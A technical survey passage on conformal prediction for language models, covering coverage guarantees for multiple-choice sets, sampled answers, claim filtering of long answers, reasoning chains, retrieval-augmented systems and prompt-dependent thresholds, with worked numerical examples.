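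### How much unevenness a good score leaves possible

If overall coverage is 90%, the mean absolute deviation can be at most 18 points. It reaches 18 points when a tenth of the inputs have 0% coverage and the rest have 100%, since 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the uncovered inputs are scattered without a pattern, every classifier has an expected L₁-ERT of zero or less. An L₁-ERT near zero can therefore occur with any true deviation from 0 to 18 points.

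A good score rules out patterns that the classifier would have found with the available data. For slabs, the bound of Cauchois and colleagues limits how large an unnoticed failure could be, and it becomes useful with enough data. Flexible classifiers such as LightGBM have no comparable bound, but a user can test their sensitivity by simulation. The user keeps the real inputs, replaces the hits and misses with random ones that follow a known pattern of uneven coverage, and checks whether the classifier finds that pattern.

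Such a test checks only the patterns the user thinks of, and some patterns are too small for any classifier to find. A region with 0.2% of the inputs contributes about three examples to a test set of 1500. If coverage there is 50% instead of 90%, the region accounts for only one or two of the roughly 150 misses in the whole test set.

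## Conformal methods for language models with guarantees on average

The methods so far assume that the user can list every candidate answer and compare each with one true answer. Neither assumption holds for a language model's reply to an open question, because the possible replies are unlimited and many wordings may be right. The user therefore has to decide what the prediction set consists of, when it counts as covering, and who judges whether it does. Three constructions from 2023 and 2024 make these choices differently, and later methods build on them.

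| Task | What the method outputs | What counts as covering | What happens if the model knows too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | some of the options | the right option is in the set | the set contains every option |
| Short free-text answers | several sampled answers | at least one of them is acceptable | calibration may find no valid setting |
| Long answers | the text with some claims removed | no remaining claim is false | the output is empty |

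All three guarantees average over prompts, so reliability can still vary between topics.

### Multiple-choice questions

A question with four options is a classification problem with four labels, so split conformal prediction needs no change. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to LLaMA-13B, an early open-weight model, on 16 subjects from the exam collection MMLU.

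1. Give the model the question and read off the scores it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next word. Convert them to four probabilities that add up to 1.
2. Repeat this with ten prompts that differ in the worked example they include, and average the probabilities.
3. Run split conformal prediction separately for each subject, with half of its questions as the calibration set and one minus an option's probability as its score.

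With a 90% target, the sets contained 2.4 options on average for marketing and 3.7 for formal logic. Options chosen at random would reach 90% coverage with 3.6 options on average, so the sets for the hardest subjects were almost useless. Still, in every subject, the model's first choice was right more often when the set was small, and in most subjects single-option sets were correct close to 90% of the time. The marginal guarantee doesn't ensure these results, but they suggest using large sets to flag questions for human review.

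Later models do better. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on 5000 MMLU questions. With the score used by Kumar and colleagues, sets with 95% coverage contained 2.4 options on average, compared with 3.8 for random choice, but 67.5% of them still had more than one option. The paper's own method reduces the share of such sets by about 10% and barely increases the average size. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, a user can ask it the same question many times and base the score on how often each option comes up, as in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025).

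### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

When there is no list of options, the user can build a set by sampling answers from the model. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates a rule for when to stop sampling. An acceptability function, which can be a person or a program, determines whether an answer is good enough.

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below one threshold, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above another. Otherwise add it to the set.
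3. Stop when a measure of confidence in the whole set reaches a third threshold, or after 20 samples. Otherwise return to step 1.

To choose the three thresholds, Quach and colleagues use a framework called Learn Then Test. For each candidate setting, they run the procedure on the n calibration prompts and count the failures, which are prompts whose set contains no acceptable answer. They then test the hypothesis that the true failure rate exceeds the tolerated rate ε. If it did, a count as low as the observed one would have probability at most

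P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ observed failures).

A setting passes if this probability is at most δ. With 100 prompts, ε = 20% and δ = 5%, it passes with 13 failures or fewer. Testing many settings would let some pass by luck, so the method uses part of the data to rank promising settings, then tests them in that order on the remaining data until one fails. This gives a calibration-conditional guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the chosen setting has a true failure rate of at most ε.

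Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets that were, averaged over error levels, less than half as large as those produced by drawing a fixed number of samples.

More samples help only if the model can produce a right answer. If every sample were acceptable with probability 0.3, independently of the others, seven samples would reduce the failure rate to 8%. But if the model always fails on 15% of prompts, no number of samples can reduce the failure rate below 15%. In practice, the lowest achievable failure rate is the rate after 20 samples. If the user asks for a lower rate, the method reports that it found no valid setting.

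*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) has the same difficulty with a different design. It draws a fixed number of answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calibrates a score based on the model's internal representations. For some calibration questions, none of the sampled answers is acceptable. Dropping these questions would limit the guarantee to questions with at least one acceptable sample. If 12% of questions have no acceptable sample and coverage on the rest is 90%, overall coverage is 79%.

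A further successor, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), calibrates the distribution from which the answers come instead of a stopping rule.

### Removing doubtful claims

A set of 20 long answers is of little use to a reader. The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) outputs a single answer and makes it less specific until it is probably correct. Each output represents the set of all statements that imply it. If the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, "Kentucky" represents a set that includes the full correct answer, "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The output is correct exactly when its set contains the truth. Vaguer outputs have larger sets. Every statement implies an empty output, so its set contains all possible answers and is equivalent to an infinite prediction interval.

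In practice, the method removes claims from the answer.

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims and give every claim a confidence, where higher means more likely to be true.
2. Label each claim as true or false. The conformity score of the answer is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or minus infinity if there is none.
3. Compute the threshold q from these scores as in split conformal prediction.
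4. Split a new answer into claims, keep those with confidence above q, and merge them into a text.

The filtered answer contains no false claim exactly when the new answer's conformity score is at most q. By the usual rank argument, this happens with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers with five claims each.

| Calibration answer | Confidence of its false claims | Score |
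|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −∞ |
| 2 | none | −∞ |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.10, 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.35, 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.30, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.62. A new answer contains five claims about a scientist: she was a chemist (confidence 0.97), came from Norway (0.81), taught in Oslo (0.70), won a prize in 1953 (0.55) and had three children (0.20). The method keeps the first three. At α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.85 and only "she was a chemist" remains. At α = 0.05, nine calibration answers are too few for a finite threshold, so the output is empty. The prize claim may well be true, but the method removes it because a false claim with higher confidence appeared in the calibration data.

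Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write, split and merge the answers. The best confidence measure was frequency, for which GPT-4 answered the same prompt five more times and counted how often each claim reappeared. On short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25–30% to 80%. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised this share by about 15 percentage points. Each data set had only 50 prompts, half of them for calibration, and the standard deviation of coverage across splits was about 9 points.

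The guarantee also assumes that merging neither adds nor removes a claim, which a language model cannot ensure. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the merged text so that users can check it.

### Limiting the share of false claims

A single false claim makes a whole answer count as wrong, however long the answer is. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others published in 2024, lets the user limit an average loss instead. The loss Lᵢ(t) of example i at threshold t must lie between 0 and 1 and must never increase as t rises. The method chooses the smallest t that satisfies

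(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. If the user also knew the new example's loss, they could choose the smallest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. By exchangeability, the new example's expected loss at this threshold would be at most α. The actual rule uses the worst possible loss, 1, in place of the new example's loss, so its threshold is at least as high and the new example's loss is no greater.

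If the loss is 1 when any false claim remains and 0 otherwise, this is the same as claim filtering. A more forgiving loss is the number of false claims that remain divided by the original number of claims. In the example, α = 0.2 allows a total loss of 1, which is five false claims in total because each answer has five claims. The threshold falls from 0.62 to 0.31, and the claim about the scientist's prize stays in the text.

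The share of false claims among those that remain can rise when the threshold does, although it may seem a more natural measure. If an answer has a true claim with confidence 0.5 and a false one with 0.6, a threshold of 0.55 raises the share from one half to one. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore score each answer with the lowest threshold above which the share of true claims never falls below a chosen level. They found that allowing some false claims gained little. Learn Then Test can also control an expected loss, with high probability over the calibration set.

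### Chains of reasoning

Steps in a mathematical solution depend on one another, so removing one can leave later steps without support. In a 2025 paper, Rubin-Toles and others represent a solution as a graph that links each step to the steps it relies on. Their method removes every step below the confidence threshold and then every step that relied on a removed one. A calibration solution counts as correct only if each remaining step is correct and so is everything it depends on.

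As a result, the filter can remove valid arguments because they are rare. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, describe a correct 12-step solution based on Vieta's formulas, a technique that the model rarely used when it solved the problem again. Key steps therefore received a frequency-based confidence of zero, and at α = 0.06 the filter removed all 12 steps. Hittesdorf and colleagues instead learn the confidence measure from up to 30 features, including a step's position and its links to other steps. They train it on a smooth approximation of the whole calibration procedure to directly maximize the number of true steps kept. With the learned measure, the filter kept nine of the 12 steps.

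They tested it on 202 competition problems that GPT-5-mini had solved in 7.3 steps on average. At α = 0.03, the learned measure kept 1.76 steps per problem, compared with 0.73 for frequency, and coverage was within half a percentage point of the target. At α = 0.02 and below, the method rejected everything. Since 81% of the solutions contained no error, the filter deleted much correct work to catch a few mistakes.

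*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold while the model is still writing. The score is a classifier's estimate of the risk that the chain so far contains a false step, plus a penalty for each step. Writing stops as soon as the score exceeds the threshold, which is set so that only a fraction α of the flawed calibration chains would reach their first false step. Across two mathematics collections and one of general questions, the method kept 14–22% of steps at a 95% target and 25–35% at 90%.

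Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee, that with probability 1 − α the output includes every correct step. At a 95% target, the method removed only 2–6% of steps. At a 90% target, 9–25% of the steps it kept were false. The score therefore doesn't separate correct steps from false ones well enough to keep most of the correct steps while removing most of the false ones.

### How much text survives when models search for evidence

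Many systems now give the model passages from a document collection before it answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let the model decide whether to search again, up to three searches per question. They then filter the claims in its answer. A claim has high confidence if some passage is similar both to the claim and to the query that found it. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the older, much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

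| Model and questions | Answers fully supported before filtering | Claims kept at 90% target | Claims kept at 95% target | Non-empty answers at 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 62% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 36% | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 70% | 43% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 60% | 27% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 34% | 12% | 21% |
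| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 56% | 39% | 60% |

At the 95% target, the stronger model kept about as much text as the weaker one, probably because both used the same similarity measure for confidence. A sentence with a wrong date is almost as similar to the source passage as the correct sentence, so a threshold that removes the wrong sentence also removes the correct one. Each collection contributed only 60 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

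The small samples also explain the sharp drop between the two targets. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target selects the highest of the 30 scores, so the most convincing false claim determines the threshold. The rank argument gives a coverage of 30/31, or 97%, which is above the target.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim gave confidence measures at least as good as those from language models asked for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

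### Empty answers count as correct

All these methods count an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claim, so all errors occur in non-empty answers. If a fraction p of answers is non-empty, up to α/p of those can contain a false claim, the same limit that applies to a group of inputs. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the 95% target allows errors in up to 5/17, or 29%, of non-empty answers. On average over the test splits, 11% of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim.

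An earlier experiment came closer to the limit. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), GPT-4o-mini answered Natural Questions with a 95% target. Filtering left 96.4% of outputs free of unsupported claims, but only 9.7% of all outputs were non-empty. Since the other 3.6% contained unsupported claims, only 63% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. The paper reports 72% because it averages the rate over test splits, including those with very few non-empty answers. By the paper's measure, an 80% target gave 70%, so the stricter target produced far more empty outputs and hardly improved the answers that remained.

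Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of outputs that are non-empty and the share of those that are correct. They also measure whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question, since a true but irrelevant remark would pass the other two tests. On biographies, mathematics and search questions, strict targets often left outputs of little use. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) reports the share of claims kept alongside coverage. The conformal guarantee doesn't limit any of these quantities except coverage.

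### Errors by the judge

The guarantee is relative to the labels in the calibration data, whether people or a model produced them. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves with the help of Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. They counted subjective claims as correct. Most later studies use a language model as the judge. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-nano and compared its labels with human ones. In both of Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote the answers also split them into claims and judged them, although it could see a reference answer when judging. Such a judge may well label its own mistakes as correct.

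A simple bound shows the effect:

P(a false claim remains) ≤ α + P(a false claim remains that the judge would accept).

If 4% of filtered answers contain a false claim that the judge would accept, a 95% target guarantees only 91%. More calibration data does not reduce that rate, but a user can estimate it by having people check a sample of filtered answers.

Quach and colleagues prove that their method remains valid if the judge used in calibration is too strict, meaning it may reject good answers but never accepts a bad one. The guarantee holds because any set containing an answer that this judge accepts also contains a good answer. The same reasoning applies to claim filtering, where a strict judge can only raise the threshold, which removes more text. But it can be hard to tell whether an automatic judge is strict. For X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues accept a report if a program extracts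 the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report. Two reports can have the same labels but differ in details that matter to the patient.

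## Making the guarantee depend on the prompt

A claim filter with one confidence threshold reaches its target on average over prompts, but its reliability varies with the topic. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, had language models write 300 texts in each of eight categories and filtered the claims at an 80% target. With Gemma 3 12B, 80% of the filtered texts overall contained no false claim, but this share ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films. With Mistral 7B, it ranged from 73% for landmarks to 86% for inventions. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since a share measured on 300 texts typically varies by about 2 points.

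Other data sets show the same pattern. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* reports that one threshold with an 80% target gave 74% coverage for biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages get few views and 85% for those with the most views. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, grouped biographies by demographic attributes such as sex and found that guarantees that held over the whole data set failed for some groups.

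### A threshold that depends on the prompt

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024), which appeared at about the same time as Liu and Wu's work, introduced a filter whose threshold varies with the prompt. The method fits the quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues to the usual claim-filtering scores. It uses features of the prompt and the unfiltered answer, which are known before filtering, so it can set a separate threshold for each new answer.

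As in the regression, the guarantee is exact with the randomized version of the threshold: the filtered answer is acceptable with probability 1 − α under every reweighting that is a linear combination of the features. If the features are topic indicators, the guarantee therefore holds within each topic. The user can choose any definition of "acceptable" under which an empty answer is always acceptable and adding claims never makes an unacceptable answer acceptable. For example, an acceptable answer might be one with no false claims, at most three false claims, or little toxic content.

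Cherian and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8516 people, accepting up to three false claims per biography. Their feature was the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page in one month, entered as a cubic polynomial. Coverage stayed close to the target at every level of popularity, whereas it varied with popularity when they used a single threshold. The method achieved this by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

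### Conditional boosting

A filter removes many true claims if its confidence measure separates true from false claims poorly. Conditional boosting learns a better measure, subject to the same conditional guarantee. In the medical experiment below, it is a weighted sum of four existing measures:

- how often the claim recurs when the model answers again;
- the probability that the model states when asked about the claim;
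- the probability that the model assigns internally to the answer "true";
- the claim's position in the text.

To learn the weights θ, the algorithm repeatedly splits the training data in two. It fits the threshold regression on one part, counts the claims kept in the other, and changes θ in the direction that increases this count.

Gradient descent needs a derivative, and the count has none because it jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold. Replacing each jump with a smooth curve solves this. The harder problem is that the threshold also depends on θ, through the regression. But a quantile regression with d features normally passes exactly through d of the calibration scores, and a tiny change in θ doesn't change which ones. If B denotes these d examples, the threshold at x is

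τ(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ Φ_B⁻¹ S_B(θ),

where Φ_B contains their features and S_B(θ) their scores. The threshold is therefore a fixed linear combination of d scores, and its derivative is the same combination of their derivatives.

For example, suppose the features are an intercept and the answer's length, and the fitted line passes through a score of 0.4 at 100 words and 0.8 at 300 words, so the threshold at 200 words is 0.6. If a change in θ lowers the two scores by 0.02 and 0.06, the threshold at 200 words falls by 0.04.

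An earlier method by Stutz and others optimised scores in a similar way but required only marginal coverage. Cherian and colleagues compared it with conditional boosting on simulated data whose noise had a standard deviation between 1 and 1000, depending on the input. The earlier method sometimes gave shorter intervals, but its coverage was very poor where the noise was large. Conditional boosting kept coverage nearly even.

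### Level-adaptive conformal prediction

Even with a good score, meeting a 90% target can require deleting most of an answer. The level-adaptive method instead gives each prompt x its own tolerated error rate α(x) and shows the user the probability 1 − α(x) next to the text. Cherian and colleagues chose α(x) so that at least 70% of the claims would usually remain.

1. On part of the training data, run the conditional filter at 50 error rates between 0 and 1.
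2. For each answer in another part, record the smallest error rate from which at least 70% of its claims survive, at that rate and all higher ones.
3. Fit the 85th percentile of these rates as a function of the features, and restrict the result to between 0.1 and 0.5. This gives α(x).
4. On fresh calibration data, fit the threshold regression again, using each example's own α(x) in the pinball loss.

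The main test used MedLFQA, a collection of several thousand medical questions from sources such as HealthSearchQA and MedicationQA. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers. The features were the lengths of the prompt and the response, the mean and standard deviation of the claims' frequency scores, and indicators for the question's source. The last step also used indicators for which interval of width 0.05 contained α(x). Each of 100 random splits had 2354 calibration and 500 test questions.

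At a fixed 90% target, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims with frequency scores and 39% with boosted scores. The level-adaptive method kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers from every source, but its stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", single-threshold filtering at 90% removed almost the whole answer, while the adaptive method kept almost all of it with a stated probability of 63%. More than a third of answers labeled 63% contain an unsupported claim.

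For biographies, the stated probability was rarely above 50% when no false claim was allowed. That is why Cherian and colleagues allowed three.

### What a stated 80% means

Let π be the stated probability. For a range of values I and a group of prompts G, the method can guarantee that

P(the answer is correct | π in I, prompt in G) = E[π | π in I, prompt in G].

If 1000 cardiology answers have labels between 75% and 80%, on average between 750 and 800 of them are correct. The average is over cardiology prompts with similar labels, the answers the model might write, and calibration sets. A label of 80% therefore doesn't mean the model would answer a particular question correctly in 80% of attempts.

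The guarantee requires a separate feature for each combination of a range and a group. The medical experiment had indicators for the ranges and for the sources, but not for their combinations. It therefore guarantees only that labels near 80% are right on average over all the medical prompts that receive them, and that labels are right on average over all prompts from one source. Answers from MedicationQA labeled 80% could be correct only 65% of the time if other sources and other labels made up the difference. Adding the combinations would take more data than some sources have. LiveQA, for example, contributed only 100 questions.

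With too few features, the guarantee can hold even when the stated probabilities are meaningless. In a simulation in the paper's appendix, the input has no relation to the answer, and the stated probability varies with the input from roughly 10% to 90%. With only an intercept, the regression gives every input the same threshold, so coverage is about 50% for every input. This matches the average stated probability, which is enough to satisfy the guarantee. Adding α(x) as a feature fixed the problem.

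In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the correctness of each claim by checking whether a reference answer supported it. Language models had written some of the reference answers.

Better confidence scores can make it possible to keep more text without lowering the stated probability. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* averages the estimates of three large models, sorts the claims from most to least likely to be true, and keeps claims while the product of their probabilities stays above a threshold. In the earlier example, the scientist's five claims have confidences of 0.97, 0.81, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20. The running products are 0.97, 0.79, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.06, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first three claims. The method calibrates a separate threshold for each group. On biographies, it kept 28% of claims with 90% coverage, while the level-adaptive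 method, set to keep about as many, kept 26% with 72% coverage.

This comparison needs some caution because the versions tested may differ from the published ones. On another data set in the same paper, with a 95% target, the method of Cherian and colleagues covered only 85% and a single threshold covered only 91%, although both methods guarantee the target on exchangeable data.

### Conditional Factuality Control

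*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the same regression to sets of sampled answers, where the goal is for each set to include at least one correct answer. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), has four steps.

1. Sample M answers to each prompt and let a separate model, the verifier, give each a loss between 0 and 1. Lower is better.
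2. Define the score of a calibration prompt as the lowest loss of any correct answer.
3. Fit these scores by quantile regression on the chosen features, including the new prompt with a trial score as before.
4. For the new prompt, keep every sampled answer whose loss is at or below the fitted threshold.

The set contains a correct answer exactly when the prompt's score is at or below the threshold. By Theorem 4.1, this happens with probability at least 1 − α under every non-negative reweighting in the span of the features. The proof treats every score as a number between 0 and 1, so it implicitly assumes that at least one sampled answer is correct for every prompt. If this assumption fails for too many prompts, the target coverage cannot be reached, as with other sampling methods.

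Ye and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For GSM8K, the features were an intercept, the average verifier loss over five sampled answers, and the square of that average. For TriviaQA, they put roughly the hardest 7.5% of prompts in a separate group, judging difficulty by how much the sampled answers disagreed and by the highest verifier loss. Each cell of the table lists overall coverage, coverage in the worst group, and the average number of answers in a set, in that order.

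| Method | TriviaQA, 80% target | GSM8K, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of top-ranked answers | 81.6%; 69.7%; 1.75 | 96.4%; 86.5%; 1.00 |
| One threshold | 80.0%; 65.1%; 1.43 | 90.4%; 56.4%; 4.36 |
| Plain regression on the features | 79.6%; 76.3%; 1.69 | 90.1%; 86.1%; 2.22 |
| CFC | 79.6%; 76.3%; 1.69 | 90.3%; 86.4%; 2.23 |
| CFC with shortened sets | 76.2%; 65.4%; 1.21 | 90.2%; 86.4%; 1.49 |

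The features greatly improved coverage in the worst group, but including the new prompt in the fit made almost no difference. Including it had a larger effect in a simulation with ten difficulty groups. With a 90% target, coverage in the worst group was 57% with one threshold, 84% with plain regression and 89% with CFC.

The version the paper calls "CFC" shortens each set by dropping every answer sampled after the best accepted one. This can remove the only correct answer, and it lowered coverage below the target on TriviaQA.

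On GSM8K, returning only the top-ranked answer worked better than any of the thresholds. That answer was correct for 96.4% of problems, and coverage in the worst group was about the same as with CFC, which needed 2.23 answers per problem. The verifier probably ranks answers to the same problem well but assigns losses that aren't comparable between problems.

Ye and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, CFC gives smaller sets than a single threshold does. Since CFC moves coverage from easy prompts to hard ones, the proof assumes that raising coverage by a point adds no more answers on hard prompts than on easy ones. The assumptions seem to fail in their simulation, where CFC's sets were smaller at the 90% target (15.5 answers instead of 16.7) but larger at every lower target (8.8 answers instead of 7.4 at 75%).

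### The generalization certificate

The guarantee in Theorem 4.1 is an average over calibration sets. A second version, CFC-PAC, is meant to give a guarantee for the one calibration set the user has. It adds a penalty (λ/2)‖β‖² on the regression coefficients and runs at the stricter level α − ε, where ε is of order √(ln(1/δ)/N) for N calibration prompts. Theorem 4.2 states that coverage is then at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, assuming bounded features and a score distribution that changes smoothly at each prompt.

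Although the paper calls this conditional coverage, the probability in the theorem averages over all prompts, so the certificate doesn't apply to each group separately. The proof also has a gap, because it takes average coverage from Theorem 4.1, which is about the regression without a penalty. The penalty adds a term to the first-order condition, which changes average coverage by about −λ times the average fitted intercept. A smaller λ reduces this error but increases the constant in ε, which is proportional to 1/λ.

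The simulations used δ = 0.9, at which the certificate would hold for only one calibration set in ten. In practice, the stricter level acted as a small safety margin. On GSM8K at the 90% target, it raised overall coverage from 90.3% to 91.9%, coverage in the worst group from 86.4% to 88.5%, and the average number of answers per set from 2.23 to 2.34.

### Adaptive conformal factuality

Rubashevskii and colleagues also filter claims, and they learn the adjustment from the text of the prompt. An embedding model turns each prompt into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and a standard compression method reduces these to 32. Each claim c has an uncertainty s(c), which is higher for more doubtful claims.

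1. For each answer in the first part of the calibration data, find V, the lowest uncertainty of any false claim. Removing all claims with uncertainty of V or more leaves only true ones.
2. Train a small neural network τ(x) to predict a low quantile of V from the embedding. At an 80% target, V should exceed τ(x) for about 80% of similar prompts.
3. On the second part, compute V/τ(x) for each of the N answers, and let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th largest value.
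4. For a new prompt, keep the claims with s(c)/τ(x) ≤ q.

If q is 0.9 and the network predicts 0.2 for a question about a landmark, the method keeps claims with uncertainty up to 0.18. If the network predicts 0.4 for a question about an invention, the limit rises to 0.36.

This is an adaptive score, so its formal guarantee is only marginal, and whether coverage is even across topics depends on the network's accuracy.

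The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B at an 80% target, averaged over 100 random splits.

| Method | Average deviation from 80% | Lowest coverage in a category | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 6.5 points | 65% | 83% |
| Adaptive, from embeddings | 0.9 points | 78% | 82% |
| One threshold per category | 0.5 points | 79% | 82% |
| Cherian and colleagues, with category indicators | 2.1 points | 81% | 89% |

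The adaptive method came close to the results of separate calibration without using the prompt's category. Rubashevskii and colleagues conclude that it also did better than Cherian and colleagues' method, but they count coverage above the target as an error. Only Cherian and colleagues' method averaged at least 80% coverage in every category, though it removed more text.

The adaptive method hardly changed the total amount of text removed. It removed more claims about artworks and fewer about inventions, and with Gemma 3 it still removed about 81% of all true claims. Its coverage within a category also varied by about 6 points between splits, compared with about 4 with a single threshold, so a user who calibrates once may see coverage that is less even than these averages suggest. The test was also favourable to the method, because prompts about cities, films and inventions form well-separated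 clusters in the embedding space.

### Where the features come from

Labels and metadata, such as the topic or source, are easy to interpret, and guarantees based on them are easy to explain. But they aren't always available. Page views exist for people with Wikipedia pages, but most questions have no equivalent. Liu and Wu also point out that Cherian and colleagues tested only a few non-overlapping groups. In their own tests with overlapping demographic groups, Liu and Wu found that adding group membership to the calibration consistently improved coverage within groups.

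An embedding can be computed for any prompt. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) uses embeddings when the new prompts come from a different population than the calibration prompts, giving more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. But embeddings mainly represent what a prompt is about. Two multiplication problems may have almost the same embedding even if one has two-digit numbers and the other has ten-digit numbers.

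Measures of the model's own uncertainty, such as disagreement between sampled answers, track difficulty more closely, but they fail when the model is consistently wrong. If it has learned a false date and repeats it in every sample, the prompt looks easy.

Groups can also come from reasoning traces, the text that many models write before answering. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, had a language model label the traces of Qwen3-8B, for example by whether the reasoning revises an earlier claim. They used the labels to correct stated confidences group by group, which is calibration rather than conformal prediction. On four question collections, adding these groups to topic groups reduced the mean squared error of the confidences by 4.5–15%. The trace groups alone also improved calibration across topics.

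### Failures that the features do not capture

A guarantee that holds for a topic as a whole can fail for groups of answers within it. In one of their examples, computer-security answers with a confidence of 70–80% had an average confidence of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were correct, so the labels looked accurate. But when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% for the rest. Confidence was too high in the first group and too low in the second, and the two errors cancelled in the topic's average.

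The same can happen with any set of features. Suppose half of all prompts contain a false premise, and this share is the same for every combination of topic, length and model confidence. If the filter succeeds on 62% of these prompts and 98% of the others, coverage is 80% at every value of the features. The coverage error then averages to zero when multiplied by any function of the features, so the guarantee holds in full. More calibration data or a more flexible regression on the same features would not reveal the problem. Coverage would also be 80% if the filter always failed on a fifth of the prompts, spread evenly across the features, and always succeeded on the rest.

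Conditioning on some features can make coverage less uniform across groups that those features don't identify. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* grouped medical questions by whether they ask for information, interpretation or action. With a target of 80%, a single threshold gave coverage of 81%, 80% and 79% in these groups. The method of Cherian and colleagues gave 76%, 84% and 85%, because its features don't identify the type of question. However, it kept 56% of claims, while the single threshold kept 6%.

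A feature that is only related to the failure may not be enough to correct it. On TriviaQA at a 70% target, Ye and colleagues tested several choices of features for the version of CFC with the stricter level and full sets. When the threshold was a linear function of the disagreement between answers, coverage in the worst group was 53%, only four points above the 49% from a single threshold. With an indicator for the hard group itself, it was 69%. The coverage gains in their other experiments also concern groups defined by the method's own features, so they don't show that coverage is even across topics.

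The failure may also be missing from the calibration data. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on ordinary biographies, then added misleading extra claims, called distractors, to the test answers, and coverage fell below the target. Adding distractors to the calibration data restored coverage, but the filter left many more answers empty.

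## What the guarantees say about one query to an AI predictor

Suppose a user asks an AI system one question and gets a prediction set from a method with 95% marginal coverage. The user can reasonably conclude that this set contains the right answer with 95% probability if the query is a random draw from the calibration population and the user knows nothing else about it. But the user can read the query, and coverage for queries like it may be very different from 95%. In the blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica found this guarantee misread as a probability for the individual case in the medical literature, including in a commentary that credits conformal prediction with "personalized measures of uncertainty".

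### How many queries can have poor coverage

Marginal coverage does limit how many inputs can have poor coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs satisfy

coverage at x ≥ 1 − α/δ.

This again follows from Markov's inequality. If more than a share δ of inputs had a miss rate above α/δ, they would push the average miss rate above α. With α = 0.05, at least 90% of inputs therefore have coverage of 50% or more. For 95% of inputs, the lower bound on coverage is zero, because α/δ is then 1 and a miss rate can't be higher than that. Marginal coverage alone can't give a better bound. For example, if a tenth of inputs have 50% coverage and the rest have 100%, the average is exactly 95%.

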